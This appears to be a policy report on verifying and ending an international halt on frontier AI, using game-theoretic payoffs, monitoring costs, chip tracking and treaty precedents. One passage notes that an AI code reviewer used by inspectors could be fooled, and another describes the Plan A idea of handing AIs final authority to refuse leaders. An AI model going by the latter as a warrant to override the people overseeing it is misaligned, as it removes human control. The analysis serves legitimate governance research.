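Gan chose the figure of 27 for illustration, and it looks high. Even the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country 0.86 at the start, more than the 0.8 it would spend on racing. The AI Futures Project expects verification equipment to add at most 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The two figures measure different things, since putting a device in a declared building is cheaper than running a spy network to find an undeclared one. Still, if money were the only cost, monitoring would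 probably be much cheaper than Gan assumes.

### How inspections turn one game into the other

Gan's payoffs make the race a prisoner's dilemma, but inspections can change that. The arithmetic here is this report's own, using Gan's payoffs. Suppose inspectors have a 40% chance of finding a breakout in time. Racing alone is then worth

0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 3.2 = 2.32

which is less than the 2.5 from mutual restraint. A country that complies while its rival cheats also does better than before, because it can sometimes restart in time:

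0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76

Mutual restraint is now the best outcome, but mutual racing (1.0) is still better than restraint against a cheat (0.76), so this is an assurance game. A country does better by complying only if it thinks the other is more than about 57% likely to comply, which is 0.24 / (0.18 + 0.24). Both countries pay for the monitoring whether they comply or cheat, so its cost doesn't affect that choice.

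| Chance of finding a breakout in time | Racing alone (T) | Restraint while the rival races (S) | Game | Critical belief | Cost of monitoring to each country, with a 12-month window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.20 | 0.60 | Prisoner's dilemma | None | 0 |
| 20% | 2.76 | 0.68 | Prisoner's dilemma | None | 0.50 |
| 40% | 2.32 | 0.76 | Assurance game | 57% | 1.15 |
| 60% | 1.88 | 0.84 | Assurance game | 21% | 2.06 |
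| 80% | 1.44 | 0.92 | Assurance game | 7% | 3.62 |

A halt plan therefore doesn't have to assume that governments already prefer mutual restraint to winning. Beijing or Washington could want to win, say so in public, and still keep a deal because it expected cheating to leave it worse off. The evidence that neither government has shown a preference for mutual restraint over winning then matters less. Each must still prefer a mutual halt to a mutual race by enough to pay for the inspectors, so making cheating unattractive can't help with a government that prefers the race.

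Monitoring does not remove the need for trust either. With a critical belief of 57%, a government that thought its rival was as likely to comply as not would still race, and Gan notes that mutual racing remains an equilibrium even under a well-monitored deal. More monitoring lowers the critical belief, but the levels in the last two rows of the table cost more than the 1.5 that the halt is worth. The most monitoring that both countries would pay for gives a 49% chance of discovery at the start and a critical belief of 36%. If monitoring cost half as much, they could afford enough for a 74% chance of discovery and a critical belief of 10%.

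### The clock

The capability gap between the two countries doesn't change while both comply. But they keep installing chips, so a secret project that starts later has more computing power and closes the gap faster. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research.

| Month of the halt | Time a secret follower needs to catch up | Value of the halt to each country after paying for monitoring (a race is worth 1.0) |
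|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

The two limits on monitoring meet at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for them. Plan A's pause, by comparison, lasts 60 months. The next table shows how this date changes when Gan alters one feature of the example at a time.

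| Change to the example | Last month in which the halt holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart after a finding | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in an open race | 10.8 |
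| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

Matched safety research makes compliance more valuable without making cheating more valuable. Gan's simulations suggest it would cut the risk during a 36-month halt by about a third. In the example, this raises the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6, which weakens the temptation to cheat and increases what each government will pay for inspectors. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises monitoring costs by more than 27%.

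The 31.8-month figure comes from the length of the proposed halt, which is 36 months in Gan's example. In the last few months, the leader would restart on schedule before a new secret project could overtake it. Extending Gan's equations to a five-year halt gives a limit of about three years if monitoring costs half the original figure. For the halt to last nearly the full five years, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of the original figure.

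All these dates assume the minimum monitoring that deters cheating, which gives a 32% chance of discovering it in time. At that level, a government certain that its rival will comply does equally well by complying or cheating, so the slightest doubt makes racing the better choice. If two countries that distrust each other insisted on a 40% chance, they would need to be only 57% sure of each other's compliance, but the limit would move from month 18.9 to about month 10.

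### What the clock assumes

Gan describes the dates as boundaries that depend on the chosen inputs, not as estimates of how long a treaty would last. In the model, findings are always true, and both governments learn of them at the same time. It also covers only one decision at a time, so it leaves out the habits and reputations that repeated renewals might build, which could make a halt easier to keep.

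False alarms would make a halt harder to keep. If monitoring had a 1% chance each month of producing a mistaken accusation that nobody could clear up, a five-year halt would have a 45% chance of at least one. In the interview by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials in constant contact, as the Allies were during the Second World War, instead of governments signing a treaty and going home. Such contact would let them check an alarm before acting on it.

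Gan also assumes that the decisive moment is when a cheat overtakes the halted leader. That might be true if the cheat could use its temporary lead as a weapon. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader during a 36-month halt, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches expert-level AI first, in month 39.6. If only that final milestone mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

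Gan also keeps the leader's opportunity to cheat fixed at 12 months, although the leader's chips multiply too. If the leader's breakout also speeds up and a 12-month head start is decisive for it, the deal holds only until month 12.4. A deal between two countries with equal AI also holds only until then if a 12-month lead is decisive, and never holds if a six-month lead is enough. Plan A makes equality more likely, because companies publish their research and laggards catch up before the pause begins.

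### Whether the clock fits Plan A

Gan has compute growing fourfold a year, faster than the available estimates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5-fold a year. *Compute Forecast*, part of the Europe 2031 scenario project, predicts that growth in the world's AI compute will slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, because the machines that print advanced chips are scarce.

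Plan A would deliberately slow growth to at most one doubling a year by having countries trade permits for compute, and actual growth could be as low as 25% a year. Gan's timeline therefore runs at least twice as fast as Plan A's terms imply. The next table extends Gan's equations to slower growth. Only the first row comes from Gan's paper, and the other figures are rough estimates.

| Growth of compute | Halt holds, with a follower six months behind | Halt holds, between equals, if a 12-month lead is decisive |
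|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year, as in Gan | 18.9 months | 12.4 months |
| Doubling each year, Plan A's upper limit | About 3 years | About 22 months |
| 25% a year, Plan A's lower figure | All 5 years | All 5 years |

So a five-year pause is feasible under Gan's other assumptions if compute grows slowly, but not if it grows at the top of Plan A's range. How fast governments let companies build data centres matters about as much as how good the inspectors are. Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, seems to accept part of this. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Larsen thinks building more data centres is wise only if hidden projects are a serious threat and both verification and the destruction of the new data centres are reliable.

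Two other differences matter at least as much, and they have opposite effects. Gan starts with a 12-month window, but Plan A's pause would begin after years of rapid construction, when Forethought expects an intelligence explosion to take days or weeks instead of a year. If a country openly abandoned the pause and used all its chips, its rivals might have only days to respond. Inspectors would see this at once, but that would help little without the power to switch off or destroy the data centres.

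Gan assumes the follower can run its normal research programme undetected. Under Plan A, however, auditors would watch the declared chips, so a secret project would have only uncounted ones. Its clock would depend on how fast that hidden stock grew, and if governments tracked every new chip from the factory, the stock would shrink as old chips wore out. Good control of chip supply could therefore slow or even stop the clock for secret projects, but not for open ones.

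### What inspectors can check about chips

The physical part of verification is the most advanced. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's scientific advisers, reports that TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, which gives inspectors a place to start counting chips. The advisers warn that developers' own reports, which many national rules already require, can't replace outside checks.

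In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) distinguish between finding chips and knowing what they are used for. Inspectors could start finding chips immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips there and installing cameras to make sure none leave. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, because chips are closer to what a treaty would restrict and come from few suppliers. Newer chips could also report their own location, but only if engineers make them much harder to tamper with.

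Knowing what a chip does is harder. An operator could keep a ledger of its chips' work, and inspectors could re-run a random sample of the entries. If a prohibited run accounted for 10,000 false entries and inspectors re-ran one entry in every thousand, they would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing all the false ones. But they would have to re-run the work in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak it, and no such data centre exists.

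| Method | What it would establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections and cameras | How many chips a declared site has, and that they stay there | Could start now, if governments allow access |
| Slow connections between small groups of chips | That known chips run existing models but can't cooperate on a large training run | Needs small changes to existing technology |
| A tamper-resistant processor attached to each chip | That the chip is doing what its owner declared | In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version could take under two years to design and test |
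| Re-running a sample of declared work | That the operator's ledger is accurate | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Tests of a rival's models | That its AI has not become more capable | Inspectors can run tests now, but can't rely on a reassuring result |

Scher and Thiergart thought strong verification was probably feasible even at short notice if governments were willing to let inspectors in, since physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. They also thought most of the methods they examined would need years of research first. A newer working paper hosted by MIRI, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, proposes a design that would also protect AI users' privacy, but it is still a first sketch, meant to be criticized before anyone builds it.

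Plan A concedes that it becomes riskier and more expensive if the equipment takes longer than one or two years. IFP, an American think tank that works on innovation policy, therefore wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures before either country needs them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks. On that view, engineers should start work before diplomats agree on a halt, because the checks available affect what diplomats can agree to.

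### What inspectors can check about research

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, asks how anyone would know whether a country was obeying research limits like those in the MIRI draft. This is difficult because early experiments need little equipment. By one estimate, researchers developed about half of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents each. The MIRI draft requires monitoring only for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents.

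Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, however, so a serious programme eventually needs more chips. Inspectors would then have a second opportunity to detect it, because they could review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for methods unpublished before the halt. This wouldn't stop a secret team from inventing something, but it would make the invention hard to use in the data centres that matter most.

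Scher lists 28 possible measures. Governments could adopt the oldest ones soonest, such as protecting whistleblowers, interviewing researchers and ordinary intelligence work. An American programme that rewards people who report financial fraud has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, and Scher would offer similar incentives to informants about secret AI projects, with asylum for their families. Companies that declare their work could have full-time auditors, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. AI tools could also read a company's code and report only violations, keeping its other secrets from the inspectors. But inspectors would need proof that the review happened every time and that nobody had fooled the reviewing AI.

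Some precedents are weaker than they look. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member can't refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. American intelligence agencies require their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists haven't established that the tests work for screening.

Even without inspections, a ban would discourage most people. Scher offers a speculative guess that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would cut the total effort to 1–10% of its previous level. These deterrents would matter most for academics and companies, because a government running a secret project could protect its staff from prosecution and pay them well.

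Automated AI research would make cheating harder to detect. Perhaps tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, few enough for governments to interview many of them. But Scher expects AI systems to be doing much or perhaps all of the research by the time a treaty takes effect. A secret project would then need few people, so whistleblowers would be less useful. Intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people does, but it works only on chips that inspectors know about. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge and remains unsure how easy verification would be overall.

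In Gan's calculation, inspectors need a 32% chance of finding a project in time, but none of these studies estimates their actual chance. It might well be higher than 32% for a large hidden site with many staff, but might not be for a small project that relied mostly on AI. The small project would be slower, though, so inspectors would have longer to find it.

### When inspection threatens the inspected

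In Gan's model, the only drawback of monitoring is the resources it uses. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the security risk that monitoring creates. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but what they see may also help its rivals attack or outcompete it. If reassuring a rival takes more access than a state can safely allow, both states will keep arming even though they would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

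Iraq shows how a state can lose by admitting inspectors. In the 1990s American intelligence used the UN inspections there to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed sites connected with those services. An AI inspector could see things more useful to a rival than the details of a missile, because a rival that understands a training method can use it immediately.

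In Gan's example, a halt at month 12 is worth 1.30 to each country after monitoring costs, compared with 1.0 for a race. If each country also loses security worth 0.3 because of inspections, the deal ends at about month 12 instead of month 18.9. If the loss is 0.64 or more, the deal never starts. One country may also lose more security than the other, and the deal lasts only as long as that country is willing to accept the loss.

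*Verification for International AI Governance* lists this trade-off among the main difficulties, along with the fact that no number of clean inspections can prove there is no hidden site. Engineers can reduce the trade-off in some cases. Slow connections between groups of chips limit a data centre's capabilities without anyone having to read its code, and a shared facility could re-run declared work without releasing its contents.

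Because research would be open under Plan A, inspectors would have few training methods to steal. But the country with the better methods could lose more security by publishing them than by allowing inspections.

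## Ending the limits without restarting the race

Inspectors can show a government that its rival isn't racing today, but not what the rival will do when the limits end. A government that expects a race at that point has reason to prepare now. It can do much of this legally, by building data centres, hiring researchers and planning later training runs. How states expect the limits to end therefore affects whether they sign an agreement and whether they keep it.

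### A two-period example

In the assurance game used earlier, mutual restraint (C) is worth 4, racing alone (T) 3, mutual racing (R) 2 and restraint against a racing rival (S) 0. Here two states play it over two periods, and the limits lapse after the first. A state that cheats in the first period keeps its lead, so it gets T twice, for a total of 6, while the other state gets S twice. If both race throughout, each gets 4.

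If both comply, each gets 4 in the first period, and the second-period payoff depends on how the limits end. If some new arrangement keeps both from racing, each gets 4 again, for a total of 8. If a race follows, each gets only 2 more, for a total of 6, which is no better than cheating.

Each state can also give up 0.5 during the first period to prepare for a race. If only one has prepared when the race starts, it gets T and the other gets S. Otherwise both get R. When a race is certain, preparing gains a state 1 against an unprepared rival and 2 against a prepared one, so both prepare. Compliance is then worth 4 + 2 − 0.5 = 5.5, and cheating from the start is worth 6. The assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma, although neither government's goals have changed.

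| Chance of a race when the limits lapse | Do the states prepare? | Mutual compliance | Cheating on a state that complies | Critical belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No | 8 | 6 | 67% |
| 20% | No | 7.6 | 6 | 71% |
| 60% | Yes | 6.3 | 6 | 94% |
| 100% | Yes | 5.5 | 6 | None |

Even in the last row, both states would rather have the deal than race from the start, but trust alone would no longer keep them in it, so they would also need penalties.

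The limits on battleships that began with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 expired at the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice that it would not continue them. Countries had prepared to build new battleships before then. Japan started designing the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, in 1934, and Britain laid down two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits expired.

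### Three endings

The plans differ in who can end the limits and in what happens if nobody agrees to end them. The entries for *A Narrow Path* are partly inferred from its structure.

| Plan | Who decides | Who could block the decision | Who would be ahead on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | The member states, after at least 20 years | Any member the joint laboratory couldn't do without | The joint laboratory |
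| MIRI draft | The United States and China, by consensus | Either of them | Nobody, if development restarts in one monitored project |
| Plan A | The United States and China, by bargaining; the scenario has them restart in 2040 | Either of them, though no formal rule gives it a veto | Several companies in several countries, roughly level, with more chips in the United States |

In *A Narrow Path*, the limits last at least 20 years and do not expire automatically. A joint laboratory would then build transformative AI for all its members. They would have no reason to prepare for a national race as long as each expected a fair share of the results. But the bans are national laws, which legislatures can repeal. If a large country repealed its ban, its scientists could bring home what they had learned at the joint laboratory.

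The MIRI draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt once alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving the problems put to them, experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse are in place, and a cautious, globally monitored project exists to do the development. Leaders could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. The other members would attend a review conference every three years but couldn't lift or prolong the halt.

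A state has little reason to prepare for a restart that its rival can veto. But a government that was behind, or that liked the status quo, could always judge the evidence on alignment insufficient and block a restart. An impatient partner would then have to wait indefinitely, give up its chips and leave, or cheat. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of someone else's secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

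Plan A would restart development in 2040, but Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the pause could go on indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, and he doubts that even a decade would be enough. If development did restart in 2040, companies would have equally capable models and enormous amounts of computing power, so a small head start could matter a great deal.

To avoid restarting the race, the scenario has AIs enforce the peace. According to Astral Codex Ten, governments would first give the final say over matters like nuclear weapons to AIs they were very sure were aligned, while people kept making everyday policy. These AIs could refuse to help a leader who tried to seize power or start a war. If they advised waiting until 2100 to build superintelligence, governments should wait. This arrangement would largely solve the problem of trust between Washington and Beijing, but only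 if both first agreed that the AIs were trustworthy. That is much harder to verify than a count of chips, and each country might give its AIs different values. Astral Codex Ten expects the AIs to settle such conflicts by bargaining.

If Plan A collapsed, each side could disable the other's new data centres. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that governments might use that power for other reasons. If China's economy depended less on AI than America's, Beijing might gain by destroying the chips on both sides. Nuclear deterrence also has a fairly clear warning signal, because radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree for months about whether a rival's AI had become dangerous. A government that foresaw these problems would hesitate to sign.

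### Matching the exit to the objective

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, reviewed eight arms-control and environmental agreements in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) and found that none defined what success would end it. Their terms for ending mostly cover a state that wants to leave early. Finke argues that an AI agreement needs conditions for relaxing the limits once the danger has passed, as well as a way for states to withdraw.

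To write conditions for ending the limits, governments would have to agree on why they are limiting AI. One may fear losing control of it, another a rival's weapons, and a third mass unemployment. Proof that AI systems reliably obey their makers would satisfy the first government but might alarm the second, since its rival's weapons would then work better. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to try to meet the letter of any condition, whether or not the danger has gone. He expects others to try to keep the limits in force after the danger has gone.

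Finke uses personal judgement to grade the possible conditions for ending the limits by how accurately they track the danger, how easily everyone can check them, and how much freedom they leave governments.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Ease of checking | Freedom left to states | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; all members must consent | Medium | High | Low | The limits may outlast the danger |
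| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | Developers prepare for the day |
| Any state may leave after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Members may dispute whether the events justify leaving |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Somebody could stage an incident, and safe old models say little about new ones |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Few governments would want to create so powerful a body |
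| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Nobody knows how much progress is enough |

Nobody can yet define the condition that best tracks the danger, so Finke would postpone defining it. The limits would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions, subject to the members' approval, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the members couldn't agree, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which states committed to research before agreeing on cuts. Finke, however, would impose limits on AI from the start because the technology moves much faster.

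Letting the limits expire unless governments agree to extend them is a sensible way to avoid choosing bad conditions in a hurry, but it lets a government that wants to race in year five refuse every extension and wait. Its rivals would expect this and prepare. Under the MIRI draft, the halt continues by default, so a government that wants to keep it can refuse every proposal to lift it. Because either default favors one side, negotiators would probably argue about it as hard as about the cap.

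Notice periods involve a similar choice. Finke suggests letting a state leave after four months' notice, compared with 12 in the MIRI draft. He reasons that a country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to match the leaders, and that members would need to be free of the agreement in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. But four months' notice gives the remaining members only four months to respond to a withdrawal. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause altogether if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

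### The American exit from the ABM Treaty

Under the MIRI draft, a state may leave if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The same wording appears in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide defences against each other's long-range missiles. The treaty had no end date. Each side accepted that it would remain vulnerable, so that neither would need more and more missiles to get through the other's defences.

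In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He said that the treaty kept the country from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks", and that the world had changed since the Soviet Union collapsed. In the terms used here, a threat from countries outside the treaty had lowered the value of mutual restraint (C), and Russia's weakness had made an arms race less frightening, which raised R. Better inspections would have made no difference, because Washington's objection to the treaty wasn't that Russia was cheating.

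Washington had also prepared for the end of the ABM Treaty. In 1999, Congress made it national policy to deploy a missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. Work on interceptor silos in Alaska began within days of the treaty's end in June 2002.

The immediate consequences were mild. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake and said it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an arms-reduction treaty that had never taken effect. But in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons designed to evade missile defences, and blamed the American withdrawal for them. Russia could take 16 years to respond because the American system was too small to stop a Russian attack, but a state whose rival left an AI halt might have only months.

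Either of the changes that ended the ABM Treaty could happen during a halt. An outsider could become a threat, which Finke considers a likely reason for a member to claim that circumstances had fundamentally changed. Or one of the two powers could fall far behind the other, because of an economic crisis or a failing chip industry, and the stronger one would then have less to fear from a race. The MIRI draft provides for members to act together against a threatening outsider. Its only remedy for the second change is the consequences a member would face for leaving. A twenty-year halt would span five American presidential terms, and any president in that time could decide that the bargain no longer made sense.

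### How long the halt should last

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They also argue that governments can shorten a long halt more easily than they can renew a short one. They doubt that AI can safely speed up alignment research, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may be dangerous before anyone has solved it.

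Kokotajlo agrees that people would probably need more than a decade without AI help, but he thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could plausibly do it in a few years. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether governments could safely get those researchers, and much less about how hard the problem is.

In Gan's simulation, the benefit of waiting longer shrinks quickly. The chance of catastrophe is 27% after a mutual pause of 12 months, 2.3% after 36 and 1.5% after 48. If that were right, a halt of decades would be hardly any safer than one of three years. But the figures assume that safety knowledge builds up steadily, which Scher and colleagues doubt. They also assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, even a two-year pause does almost no good.

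The case against long halts is that they break down over time. Friedman reports that the team behind Plan A estimates a roughly 48% chance that its deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the yearly risk stayed the same, the chance would be 28% over five years, 73% over 20 and 96% over 50. The early years may well be the riskiest, in which case the 20- and 50-year figures are too high.

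Decay alone doesn't make a short halt better. At the same constant risk, a halt planned for 20 years would last 11 on average, and one planned for five years would last a little over four. The longer plan allows nearly seven more years of safety research but is much more likely to end in disorder. If states expect that disorder, the halt is also weaker while it lasts. If every failure led to a race, the critical belief in the two-period example would be about 74% for the five-year halt and 99% for the 20-year one.

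Supporters of a long halt can answer that some arms-control treaties last longer than others. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, but no state has ever withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975. A state can cheat without withdrawing, though, as the Soviet Union did. A halt backed by inspections and limits on chips would at least be harder to violate in secret.

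Astral Codex Ten adds a reason not to wait too long even if the deal holds. Aligned AI might reduce other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and the cumulative risk from these grows while governments wait. The blog's author expects the risk from delay to overtake the remaining risk from AI after decades, not centuries. Someone who shares MIRI's view of alignment would put that point much later, since a pandemic would probably leave survivors and a misaligned superintelligence might not.
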